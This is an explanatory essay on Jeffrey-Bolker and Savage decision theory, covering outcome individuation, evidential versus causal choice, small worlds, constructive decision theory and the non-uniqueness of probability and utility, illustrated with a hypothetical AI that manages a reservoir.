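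Broome thinks this follows from Bolker's axioms. Since the algebra is atomless, every proposition breaks down into more specific ones, and he concludes that no proposition has a utility independent of probability judgments. This conclusion is a little too strong. Coin tosses are enough to make an algebra atomless, and the authority doesn't care how the coins land. If it cared only about the water level, every more specific version of "normal level" would be worth 8, and so would their average, whatever their probabilities. Atomlessness ensures that every proposition can be divided further, but we need examples like the swim to show that the parts can differ in value.

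Broome acknowledges that complete possible worlds might be an exception. A complete world settles everything, including whether the swimmer gets cramp and whether they drown, so no uncertainty is left to affect its value. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, similarly suggests looking at maximally specific propositions to factor out the effect of an agent's beliefs. An atomless algebra can't contain a proposition that is true in just one world, because such a proposition couldn't be split further. But only Bolker's proof needs the algebra to be atomless. Jeffrey's formula works without that condition, and Joyce writes the formula as a sum over the most specific propositions.

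We can therefore understand an objective defined over propositions in two ways. If the propositions include complete worlds, the values of those worlds are basic, and we can derive all other values from them and the agent's probabilities. If they don't, no values are basic, and the objective only has to assign propositions numbers that satisfy the formula. The second is closer to what the authority's engineers would do in practice. They can't score complete worlds, but they can score "normal level" at 8 and revise that score when they learn about the turbines.

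Broome's interest in the question was political. Some economists believe a government should respect what people want without adopting their beliefs, and so should use people's preferences about outcomes but make its own forecasts. The water authority might likewise ask residents to score floods and droughts, and let the AI estimate the probabilities. But a resident may give "drought" a low score because they expect the city to cut off the water supply. If the city would never do this, the AI's objective will reflect a false belief as well as the resident's values. Asking about more specific outcomes, such as "a drought in which the water supply continues", would help, though the new scores might depend on other beliefs.

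### Agents that are part of the world

An AI that runs a reservoir is itself a physical system, and it may need to reason about its own program and hardware. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) sets out two conditions for a theory of such agents. Richness requires the theory to cover every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about the agent itself. Austerity requires the theory to leave out anything the agent thinks impossible.

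Herrmann and colleagues argue that Savage's theory fails both tests. It isn't rich enough because it keeps acts separate from states, so the AI has a probability for "it rains" but none for "I hold the water tonight". It isn't austere because the rectangular field assumption requires the agent to rank impossible acts, including one on which a coin toss determines whether there is a nuclear attack. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory passes both tests because its algebra includes propositions about the agent's own acts and beliefs as well as propositions about the weather, and the agent can leave out whatever it is certain won't happen.

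One reader commented that Savage's theory can be rich too if we stretch its terms, so that an act is anything the agent ranks and a state is anything that, together with an act, produces an outcome, even if we wouldn't ordinarily call them acts or states. This makes the theory less austere, and it works up to a point. We could include facts about the AI's hardware among the states, for example. But if we included "the AI holds the water tonight", Savage's theory would need an outcome for releasing the water tonight in a state where the AI holds it.

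An event can have probability zero and still be possible. Tomorrow's rainfall will be some exact number of millimetres, but if rainfall varies continuously, every exact number has probability zero. The Jeffrey-Bolker algebra can include only ranges, such as "between 12 and 13 millimetres", so the theory counts some events as impossible that we would ordinarily call possible. This probably doesn't matter for a reservoir, because gauges measure ranges anyway.

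Austerity also makes it harder to reason about what might have been. Suppose the AI holds the water, the valley floods, and investigators ask whether releasing it would have been better. By then the AI is certain that it held the water, so "the AI released the water" is no longer in its algebra. One of the post's authors replied to a comment about this with an example. Someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other nothing, and learns after each choice what was in both. When they say "I should have entered the other room", the useful part of the thought may be a lesson about which room to enter next time. The author accepted that not every counterfactual thought can be explained this way. Such a lesson would help the AI prepare for the next storm, but investigators deciding whether to compensate the valley's residents need to know what would have happened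 that night if the AI had released the water.

We may not need Bolker's theorem. Jeffrey's formula and the usual axioms of probability already define the theory, so we could start from those instead of deriving them from preferences. Like Savage's theorem, Bolker's matters mainly to engineers who want to infer an AI's probabilities and utilities from somebody's preferences instead of specifying them by hand.

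### Good news and good decisions

The main objection to Jeffrey's theory is that it does not distinguish making something happen from getting evidence that it will. Broome illustrates this with a prisoners' dilemma in which you and your twin each choose to be nice or nasty. Each cell of the table gives your payoff, then your twin's.

| | Twin acts nice | Twin acts nasty |
|---|---|---|
| You act nice | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
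| You act nasty | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

You each care only about your own payoff, and neither of you can influence the other. But you think so alike that your twin will probably do whatever you do, say with probability 0.9. Then acting nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Acting nice is more desirable whenever the probability of a match is above 7/11, or about 0.64.

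Most people who have considered the case think this is the wrong answer. If your twin acts nice, you get 7 by acting nasty and 5 by acting nice. If your twin acts nasty, you get 1 by acting nasty and 0 by acting nice. Acting nice is evidence that your twin will too, but it doesn't cause your twin to do so. If we treat your twin's choice as a state in Savage's theory, its probability doesn't depend on what you do, so acting nasty has the higher expected utility whatever that probability is.

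Jeffrey's formula handled the smoker well because it used the probability of a long life given each act. If it goes wrong with the twins, it does so for the same reason. Smoking causes shorter lives, whereas your choice doesn't cause your twin's, but conditional probabilities don't reflect this difference. The problem can arise without identical twins. In one of Broome's examples, someone is deciding whether to join a union when people like them will probably make the same choice. The problem could also arise for an AI if copies of the same program controlled the gates of two neighbouring reservoirs.

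Broome replies that we should use the theory to value things, not to make decisions. Even if you ought to act nasty, there is a natural sense in which it would be better for you if you acted nice. If you learned that you were going to act nice, you would have good reason to be pleased, because your twin probably would act nice too. Broome thinks that Jeffrey's theory captures this sense of "better" and that causal theories such as Savage's can't. He accepts that valuations must eventually help us decide what to do, but the connection can be indirect, as when a government works out how good various policies would be for people before choosing between them. This is a reasonable defence of desirability as a measure of value, but the objection still applies in full to an AI that performs whichever act has the highest desirability, because that AI uses the theory to make decisions.

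Herrmann and colleagues distinguish between a framework, which represents an agent's beliefs and values, and a rule for choosing acts. Evidential decision theory is one such rule, which is to choose the act with the highest desirability. Causal decision theory uses probabilities that reflect what each act would bring about, and we can apply it to the same propositions.

Joyce worked out how to do this in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*. His theorem, which builds on Bolker's, concerns an agent's beliefs and preferences under a supposition. You can suppose that you act nice either by treating it as something you have learned, which raises the probability that your twin acts nice to 0.9, or by asking what would happen if you were to act nice, which leaves that probability unchanged. If it was 0.5, acting nice is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 and acting nasty is worth 0.5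 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4, so you should act nasty. Only the probabilities differ between the two calculations; the payoffs are the same. Joyce concludes that evidential and causal theorists agree about what value is but disagree about the point of view from which we should evaluate acts. In his 2000 paper he says that Jeffrey's theory is "not viable as a logic of decision", but that every reasonable decision theory, including causal decision theory, must incorporate its account of belief and desire.

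Savage's acts can be reintroduced in a similar way. *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley, 2006) adds conditional prospects, such as "if it rains, the valley floods", to the ordinary propositions and derives the main claims of both Savage and Jeffrey as special cases.

Joyce's causal version requires more from the AI's designer, because the AI needs beliefs about what its acts would cause as well as a probability for every proposition. Jeffrey was proud that his own theory used no causal notions. The causal version may also have to give up some austerity. One of the post's authors conceded that certain causal theories would violate a strict version of the austerity condition, though none would require the agent to rank as many impossible acts as Savage's does.

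## How finely must outcomes be described?

Suppose the reservoir AI plans a month at a time, and dry and wet months are equally likely. If it holds the water, the level stays normal in a dry month and the valley floods in a wet one. If it releases the water, there is a drought in a dry month and a normal level in a wet one. The authority still scores a drought at 2 and a flood at 0. But a normal level is now worth 8 in a dry month, when the farms below the dam depend on stored water, and only 4 in a wet month, when they have rain.

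Holding is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 and releasing is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the AI should hold. But if "normal level" has a single score x, holding is worth 0.5x and releasing is worth 1 + 0.5x, so releasing is better by 1 whatever x is.

The coarse outcome also breaks state neutrality, Savage's requirement that an agent rank outcomes in the same order in every state. One more outcome is enough to show this. Say that a slightly low level is worth 6 in either kind of month. In a dry month the authority prefers a normal level to a slightly low one, by 8 to 6, and in a wet month it prefers the slightly low one, by 6 to 4. Splitting "normal level" into "normal level in a dry month" and "normal level in a wet month" repairs the ranking, because each outcome now has one score. (Under the rectangular field assumption, the AI must then also rank acts that yield the dry-month outcome in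 a wet month.)

One split may not be enough. The value of a normal level in a dry month could depend on what the farmers have planted, and the value of that crop could depend on its price.

### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage saw this difficulty. In his example, Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. Each of these three apparently certain "consequences" is really a gamble. The convertible is worth more if Jones gets the long vacation he hopes for in a warm part of the country, and he would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the cash. Savage concluded that a consequence is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated". The thesis *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* calls it "option uncertainty" when an agent can't assign a unique consequence to every state, and argues that Savage's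 theory doesn't cover such cases.

Savage called a simplified problem like Jones's a small world. The grand world leaves nothing out, and in it a person makes just one decision, which is how to live. He thought this idea highly unrealistic, but used it to work out how a simplification can go wrong. A state in a small world is a set of grand-world states, and a consequence in a small world is a grand-world act. "Normal level", for instance, is a grand-world act that gives one result in dry months and another in wet ones.

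A small world is completely satisfactory if it obeys the postulates and yields the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world. Savage called such a small world a microcosm. A pseudo-microcosm also obeys the postulates, but its probabilities or utilities may differ from those of the grand world.

Suppose the authority's engineers list only two outcomes, a normal level and a flood, and use bets to find out how likely the authority thinks a dry month is. A bet that gives a normal level in a dry month and a flood in a wet one is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 to the authority. The opposite bet is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. If the engineers assume that a normal level is equally good in both kinds of month, they will conclude that the authority thinks a dry month twice as likely as a wet one, and give it a probability of 2/3. Savage's formula for the probability that such bets reveal is

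Q(B) = E(h − g | B) · P(B) / E(h − g),

where h is the better prize, g the worse one, P the agent's real probability, and E an expected value. For a dry month this is 8 × 0.5 / 6 = 2/3.

Savage was somewhat surprised to find that the utilities are correct in any pseudo-microcosm. A normal level is worth 6 on average, and a utility of 6 with a probability of 2/3 gives the two bets their correct values of 4 and 2. The engineers would predict the authority's choices between these bets perfectly, but they would make mistakes if they used the probability for other decisions. Suppose extra pumps cost 4 and save 10 in a wet month. If the probability of a wet month is 1/2, its real value, hiring them gains 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. If the AI uses 1/3 instead, hiring them seems to lose 0.67, so it would wrongly leave the valley without them.

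Adding a third outcome can reveal the mistake. A drought is better than a flood by 2 in either kind of month, so with those prizes the authority is indifferent between betting on dry and betting on wet. When the better prize is a normal level, it prefers to bet on dry. This violates Savage's P4, under which the size of the prize must not affect which event an agent would rather bet on. P4 can't fail when there are only two outcomes. But adding outcomes doesn't always reveal the mistake. If everything the authority cared about mattered half as much in wet months, all its bets would imply a probability of 2/3 for a dry month, and none of the postulates would fail. Savage constructed a mathematical example of this kind.

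Savage also worked out that, in a small world that obeys the postulates, the probabilities are right if there are two outcomes, one better than the other, whose average difference in value is the same given any event. Drought and flood meet this condition here. But nobody can check the condition by looking only at the small world, and Savage conceded that verifying it seems to require "taking the grand world much too seriously". He still felt that the danger of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm was remote.

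That confidence is reasonable for lotteries, since the numbers on the winning tickets don't normally affect what a car is worth to the winner. It is less reasonable for a reservoir, where the weather changes the value of almost everything. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, and that the analogy is sometimes poor. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce names small-world decisions and constant acts as the two main problems with Savage's theorem. But other theories of choice also have to simplify. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, accuses some critics of a double standard, because they fault probabilistic theories for failing on grand-world problems but praise their own theory for how it handles small-world ones.

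### Partition invariance

Jeffrey's formula gets the reservoir decision right even if we describe outcomes only by the water level. "The AI holds and the level is normal" happens only in a dry month, so its desirability is 8. "The AI releases and the level is normal" happens only in a wet month, so its desirability is 4. If the AI is equally likely to hold and to release, "the level is normal" has a desirability of 6, but the formula doesn't use that number to value either act.

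We can also divide the possibilities in other ways. Suppose a seasonal forecast predicts a dry month half the time and a wet month the other half, and each prediction is correct 80% of the time.

| Partition | Hold | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Water level | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 |
| Forecast (dry, wet) | 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 4 | 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 3 |
| Forecast and actual weather | 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 = 4 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 3 |

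The 6.4 in the second row is the value of holding after a dry forecast, 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0.

The results agree because a correctly weighted average of averages equals the overall average. If we split a proposition p into parts pᵢ, and each part into smaller parts pᵢⱼ, then P(pᵢ | p) · P(pᵢⱼ | pᵢ) = P(pᵢⱼ | p), so the two-step calculation gives each small part the same weight as the one-step calculation. Any two partitions of p have a common refinement, which we get by intersecting their parts. Each partition gives the same result as that refinement, so the two partitions agree with each other.

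Partition invariance depends on averaging, which some theories of choice don't use. For example, a cautious rule might start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. If utilities of 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, the gamble is worth (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 0.56 under this rule. If the two lower outcomes are treated as one, that combined outcome is worth (1/2)² × 1 = 0.25, and the whole gamble is worth 0.25 + (1/3)² × 1.75 = 0.44. An AI using this rule would therefore need a set level of detail for describing outcomes before it could value anything.

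Jeffrey's formula avoids that problem only if the parts already have coherent values. Suppose the engineers enter a value of 6 for a normal water level after either act. When they split each act by water level, holding is worth 3 and releasing 4. When they split it by weather and enter the month-by-month scores, holding is worth 4 and releasing 3. The engineers can tell from the mismatch that their numbers are incoherent, but not which ones to change. They still have to notice that farms need stored water more in dry months.

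Partition invariance doesn't remove every unrealistic requirement either. Joyce discusses a theory by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn that assigns values to acts conditional on events, using a formula that is also partition-invariant. One of its axioms requires, in effect, that for any two events there is some act the agent would prefer given the first event to the same act given the second. If the first event is an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and the second is a thousand years of peace and prosperity, some act would have to be more attractive given the asteroid. Joyce says there is no such act.

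### Can the axioms rule anything out?

If we may split outcomes whenever an axiom fails, the axioms can't rule out any behavior. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, illustrate this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone takes the medium piece of cake when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small piece when offered only the small and the medium. This violates the contraction property, which says that an option chosen from a set should also be chosen from any subset that contains it. But perhaps the person is being polite and never takes the largest piece. If we describe their choice as "the next-to-largest piece" both times, they choose the same option from both sets and no longer violate the property.

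The same method works for any pattern of choices. If an AI picks A over B, B over C and C over A, we can remove the cycle by including the available alternative in each option's description, as Maurice did with staying home. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without constraints on redescription "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

Broome proposed that we should distinguish two outcomes if and only if some difference between them would make it rational to prefer one to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his related view that the desirability of a fully specified option shouldn't change with the alternatives. The option's description should include any context that matters to the agent and leave out the rest.

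Under Broome's principle, the authority may distinguish a normal level in a dry month from one in a wet month, because farms need the water more when it is dry. It may not distinguish a normal level on a Tuesday from one on a Wednesday if nothing else depends on the day. Suppose the AI has the same forecast on both days but strictly prefers to release water on Tuesday and hold it on Wednesday. We can then say that the AI has made a mistake, which we could not say if outcomes could be split without limit.

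Critics object to the word "rational". Baccelli and Mongin point out that calling a preference rational could mean only that it fits with the agent's other attitudes, or that it is itself justified. In the first sense, almost any preference is rational, even a preference for normal levels on Tuesdays if the agent likes Tuesdays. In the second sense, decision theorists have to settle whether politeness is appropriate before they can assess someone's choice of cake. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez doubts that we can give the required notion of rationality any independent basis.

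Dreier objects that, as with Maurice, someone may not actually have the preference that would make their choices consistent. Someone who takes the small piece of cake might be confused rather than polite. This suggests separating outcomes only where the agent actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the available principles, though they note that it requires finding out both whether the agent draws the distinction and whether it ranks the two outcomes as we suppose. Asking people such questions about Allais's choices seems hopeless to them. They would use Broome's principle where evidence about the agent is impractical to collect or unnecessary.

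Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescriptions can be incomplete. We can present Allais's choices with an urn of 100 numbered balls and prizes in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to prefer A to B and D to C. The sure-thing principle forbids this, because A and B differ in the same way as C and D, and the two pairs differ only in the prize that both options share on balls 12–100. The usual redescription adds regret to B's result on ball 11, because A would have guaranteed a prize. But someone who chose A and drew ball 5 has missed out on 500, and should presumably regret that too. Once we include every regret, whether the redescription reconciles Allais's preferences with the principle depends on how large the regrets are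 relative to each other.

Baccelli and Mongin think a more important problem is that redescriptions are disconnected from the rest of decision theory, which already includes full theories of regret. They recommend that anyone who appeals to regret use such a theory and work out what it implies. In Allais's case, they find that the full theory can either preserve the axiom or reproduce his choices, but not both. They get a better result for Daniel Ellsberg's paradox about bets with unknown chances, where the redescription changes the states as well as the outcomes.

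Schwarz replies that he would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utility function instead. He cites Mongin and Baccelli's (2020) view, in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, that modelling regret this way would be "utterly unpractical", and allows that they may be right. His approach looks more promising for an artificial system, because its designers can decide in advance what the utility may depend on. The authority could let the score for a normal level vary only with the month and the needs of the farms, and not, for example, with the day of the week.

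### Outcomes built from programs

The approaches so far require someone to supply the states and outcomes. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) observe that people actually choose between options like "buy 100 shares of IBM", and also make plans that depend on what they find out. They treat each option as a short program in a simple language and derive the states and outcomes from the agent's preferences between programs.

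The language has a finite set of primitive tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world, and a finite set of primitive choices. Tests can be combined into longer ones using "and" and "not". If t is a test and a and b are choices, then "if t then a else b" is also a choice, so programs of this form can be nested. Suppose the reservoir AI sets its rule before the month begins, and the first week's rainfall shows whether the month is dry. The AI can write "if the month is dry then hold else release".

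An atom is a complete set of answers to the primitive tests. One test gives two atoms, and n tests give 2ⁿ. Each program assigns a primitive choice to every atom, much as a Savage act assigns an outcome to every state. The agent also has a theory, which is a set of tests it treats as always true, and we can ignore any atom that contradicts the theory.

The theory matters because two descriptions of the same fact are different tests unless the agent connects them. Blume and colleagues use this to explain an experiment by McNeil and others (1982) on treatments for lung cancer. Some participants read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period and 34 are alive after five years, and that of 100 people who have radiation therapy, all live through the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same figures as numbers of deaths. Radiation was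 preferred by 18% of the first group and 44% of the second. Someone whose theory doesn't include "90 live if and only if 10 die" can rank the treatments differently in the two versions without violating the axioms. Similarly, an AI might not connect "the level is above 40 metres" with "the level is less than 10 metres below the top of the 50-metre dam".

The main axiom, cancellation, applies to two lists of programs, a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ, that select each primitive choice equally often in every atom. If each of a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ is at least as good as the corresponding b, then bₙ must be at least as good as aₙ. Otherwise the first list would be better overall, even though both lead to the same choices in every atom.

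For example, let the first list be "if dry then hold else release" and "if dry then release else hold", and let the second be "release" and "hold". In each atom, both lists contain one "hold" and one "release". If the AI likes "if dry then hold else release" at least as much as "release", it must like "hold" at least as much as "if dry then release else hold". Both comparisons are about whether to hold or release in a dry month, so this is an instance of the sure-thing principle.

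Cancellation also implies transitivity, and it rules out some rankings that transitivity and the sure-thing principle allow. Let (x, y) mean "if dry then x else y", and suppose the AI can also half-open the gates. If it ranks (hold, release) at least as high as (release, hold), and (release, half-open) at least as high as (half-open, release), then cancellation requires it to rank (hold, half-open) at least as high as (half-open, hold). Blume and colleagues construct a ranking of nine acts that is transitive and obeys the sure-thing principle but violates this requirement.

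Their first representation theorem shows that a complete ranking of any set of these programs satisfies cancellation if and only if it orders them by expected utility for some choice of states, outcomes, probability and utility. The atoms can serve as the states. The agent doesn't have to rank every program, so the engineers can leave out rules the AI could never carry out, such as one that depends on whether the dam has a hidden crack.

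The ranking can also be incomplete. A slightly stronger version of cancellation then guarantees a set of probability-utility pairs such that the agent likes one program at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every pair. If we want a single utility function, each state must record both the answers to the tests and one of the ways the agent could complete its ranking, as if the agent were uncertain about its own preferences.

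A second theorem also covers programs that choose at random, for example by holding with probability 0.3 and releasing otherwise. It requires a continuity condition and a version of cancellation for these mixtures. If the ranking is also complete, the expected utilities of the programs are unique up to a positive affine transformation.

The probabilities are not unique in either theorem. The proofs use pairs such as "hold in a dry month" as outcomes, so no outcome appears in two states. We can therefore choose any probability that is positive for every atom and adjust the utilities to compensate. Both columns of utilities below represent the same preferences.

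| Outcome | Utility if P(dry) = 0.5 | Utility if P(dry) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold in a dry month | 8 | 5 |
| Hold in a wet month | 0 | 0 |
| Release in a dry month | 2 | 1.25 |
| Release in a wet month | 4 | 10 |

Under either column, holding is worth 4, releasing is worth 3, "if dry then hold else release" is worth 6, and "if dry then release else hold" is worth 1. Any random mixture of these programs also has the same value under both columns.

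Outcomes can therefore be too fine as well as too coarse. Splitting "normal level" by month let the authority's scores fit the axioms, but if every outcome mentions the state it occurs in, nobody can infer from the AI's choices how likely it thinks the states are. Blume and colleagues accept this, and write that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if the chosen outcome space "has some justification external to our theory".

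Their third theorem lets the modeller supply the outcomes, such as sums of money. It again uses programs with random choices, and it requires a best and a worst outcome. It also requires a complete ranking of the supplied outcomes and lotteries over them, and this ranking must stay the same whichever test is true. Sometimes the theorem also requires states that the agent can't describe. Suppose the only outcomes are getting $50,000 and getting nothing, and someone ranks buying 100 shares of Google between them. Buying the shares must then lead to $50,000 in one state and nothing in another, even if the buyer's language has no test for whether Google is a good investment.

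The modeller can still supply the wrong outcomes. If the engineers supply only "normal level" and "flood", the authority's preferences meet all the conditions, since a normal level is better than a flood in either kind of month. A bet that gives a normal level in a dry month and a flood otherwise is worth 4 to the authority, and so is a lottery with a 2/3 chance of a normal level and a 1/3 chance of a flood. The authority would therefore be indifferent between them, and the theorem's construction gives a dry month a probability of 2/3, the same wrong answer the engineers got from Savage's bets.

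## Why do preferences not fix a single Jeffrey-Bolker probability and utility?

Bolker's existence theorem shows that a suitable ranking of propositions can be represented by a probability P and a second measure V, with the desirability of each proposition equal to V/P. Many other pairs usually represent the same ranking. In Savage's theory we can choose only the zero and the unit of utility, but in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory we can also change the probabilities, as long as we change the desirabilities to match.

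### Bolker's uniqueness theorem

In Broome's statement of the theorem, P and V are one pair of measures on a complete atomless Boolean algebra, and P′ and V′ are another. The two pairs represent the same preferences if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

V′ = aV + bP and P′ = cV + dP,

and these conditions hold:

- ad − bc > 0
- cV(T) + d = 1
- cV(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every proposition A except the impossible one.

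T is the tautology, the proposition that is true in every possible world. The condition on T gives it a probability of 1 under P′, and the last condition gives every possible proposition a positive probability. The condition ad − bc > 0 prevents the change from turning the ranking upside down. If we write U for desirability and divide V′ by P′, we get

U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d),

which is a fractional linear transformation. If c is 0, then d is 1, the probabilities stay the same, and U′ = aU + b is the familiar change of unit and zero. The extra freedom comes from c. Jeffrey called such changes perspective transformations.

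The formulas are simpler if T has a desirability of 0 in both representations, which we can always arrange by subtracting a constant. Propositions with positive desirability are then good news compared with what the agent already expects, and propositions with negative desirability are bad news. This makes b = 0 and d = 1, so

U′ = aU/(cU + 1) and P′ = P(1 + cU),

where a > 0 and 1 + cU(A) > 0 for every possible A. If c is positive, good news becomes more probable and bad news less probable. Bad news also becomes worse, by just enough to compensate, since P′U′ is always a times PU.

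We can check that the ranking survives by subtracting one new desirability from another:

U′(A) − U′(B) = a(U(A) − U(B)) / ((1 + cU(A))(1 + cU(B))).

Everything on the right except U(A) − U(B) is positive, so A is better than B after the change exactly when it was better before.

### Four kinds of year

Suppose the water authority thinks next year will be excellent, good, poor or terrible for the valley, each with probability 1/4. The desirabilities of these four kinds of year are 2, 1, −1 and −2, which average 0. (Coin tosses can again make the algebra atomless.) With a = 1 and c = 1/4, the probability of an excellent year becomes 0.25 × (1 + 2/4) = 0.375, and its desirability becomes 2/1.5 = 1.33. The table lists every combination of the four from best to worst.

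| Next year is | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.25 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| excellent or good | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6875 | 1.09 |
| good | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3125 | 0.8 |
| excellent, good or poor | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.875 | 0.57 |
| excellent or poor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.44 |
| excellent, good or terrible | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.8125 | 0.31 |
| excellent or terrible | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| good or poor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
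| any of the four | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| excellent, poor or terrible | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.6875 | −0.36 |
| good or terrible | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4375 | −0.57 |
| good, poor or terrible | 0.75 | −0.67 | 0.625 | −0.8 |
| poor | 0.25 | −1 | 0.1875 | −1.33 |
| poor or terrible | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.3125 | −2.4 |
| terrible | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |

Both columns of desirabilities fall from top to bottom, with ties in the same places, but the probabilities are ordered differently. "Poor or terrible" is twice as probable as "excellent" under the original probabilities (0.5 against 0.25), but less probable under the new ones (0.3125 against 0.375). Someone who knew all of the authority's preferences still couldn't tell which of the two it thinks more likely.

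Here c can be any number between −1/2 and 1/2, so the probability of an excellent year can be anything between 0 and 1/2. The preferences still imply that an excellent year is less likely than not. They also fix the probability of "excellent or terrible" at 0.5, because its desirability is 0 and the factor 1 + cU is therefore 1.

If we combine the new desirabilities with the old probabilities, "excellent, good or terrible" is worth (1.33 + 0.8 − 4)/3 = −0.62 and "good or poor" is worth (0.8 − 1.33)/2 = −0.27, so "good or poor" ranks higher. But the authority prefers "excellent, good or terrible", by 0.33 to 0. The new desirabilities give the correct ranking when used with the new probabilities, so we can't safely separate a utility from the probability it came with. An engineer would make this mistake by taking utilities from a fitted model of the authority's preferences and probabilities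 from somewhere else.

### Propositions as arrows

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov observed that different mixes of probability and utility can express the same preferences. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant later found a way to draw this. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin of a graph to the point (P, V), where P is its probability and V is its probability times its desirability. "Excellent" ends at (0.25, 0.5) and "terrible" at (0.25, −0.5). To join two incompatible propositions with "or", we add their arrows tip to tail, because P and V both add up. An arrow's slope is V/P, the proposition's desirability, so the agent prefers arrows with higher slopes.

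Changing the unit of utility stretches the picture vertically. Adding a constant to every desirability raises each tip in proportion to how far right it is. The change in our example moves the tips sideways without changing their heights. "Excellent" moves right to (0.375, 0.5), and "terrible" moves left to (0.125, −0.5). The slopes keep their order as long as every arrow still points to the right. If c reached 1/2, "terrible" would point straight down and have a probability of zero.

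Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision Symposium in honor of Richard Jeffrey*, described the same freedom in terms of dimensions. The measures we can make by adding multiples of P and V form a plane. Any measure in that plane that is positive for every possible proposition can serve as a probability once we rescale it to give T a value of 1. If the positive measures all lie along one line, rescaling leaves a single probability, which Bolker called "classic uniqueness". If they fill a two-dimensional wedge, as in our example, there are many probabilities, and he called this kind of uniqueness "weird". The space is a plane because of the axiom of Impartiality. Without it there could be three or more dimensions, and Bolker left open what that would mean.

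### Values without limits

The most extreme desirabilities limit the values c can take. Suppose the authority also thinks a catastrophe with a desirability of −1,000 is possible, though so improbable that the other numbers barely change. Then c must be less than 0.001, so the probability of an excellent year can't rise above about 0.2505. If desirability has no lower bound, c can't be positive, and if it has no upper bound, c can't be negative. When it is unbounded in both directions, c must be 0, so the preferences fix a single probability and a utility that is unique up to the choice of unit and zero.

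Theories like Savage's have to exclude unbounded utilities because of the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and then wins a prize. The prize has utility 2 if the first head comes on toss one, 4 if on toss two, 8 if on toss three, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. If an agent must rank every assignment of prizes to events, and there is no limit to how good the prizes can be, it must rank a game like this. A Jeffrey-Bolker agent only has to rank what it thinks possible, so it can have unbounded utilities if very good and very bad things become improbable quickly enough.

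A utility that is unbounded in only one direction doesn't fix a unique probability and utility. Suppose the authority could face ever worse years, with desirabilities that fall below −1.9 and approach −2 but never reach it. With c = 1/2, a desirability of −1.9 becomes −38 and −1.99 becomes −398, so the new values have no lower limit even though the preferences are the same. Broome concludes that an unbounded utility doesn't have to involve anything extremely desirable or undesirable. Utilities that are unbounded in both directions are different, because no permitted change makes them bounded. But Broome complains that nobody has explained what such preferences are like. They have no best or worst proposition, but neither do some preferences with bounded utilities.

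Joyce thinks rational agents should never have unbounded preferences, and gives the St. Petersburg game as a reason. Broome's point about impossible gambles is a partial answer. But if an agent with unbounded preferences came to believe that someone might really offer it the game, it would have to assign infinite value to playing, which the Averaging axiom rules out. Most objectives will presumably be bounded, so their designers need some other way to choose between representations.

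### Adding beliefs

Ramsey, Savage and others hoped to derive the laws of rational belief from the laws of rational preference. Joyce argues that this fails in Jeffrey's theory. Suppose the authority believes that "excellent" is more probable than "good", and also that "not excellent" is more probable than "not good". No probability function allows both. But the authority's preferences fit a higher probability for "excellent" if c is positive and for "good" if c is negative. These preferences don't settle either comparison, so they don't conflict with the authority's incoherent beliefs.

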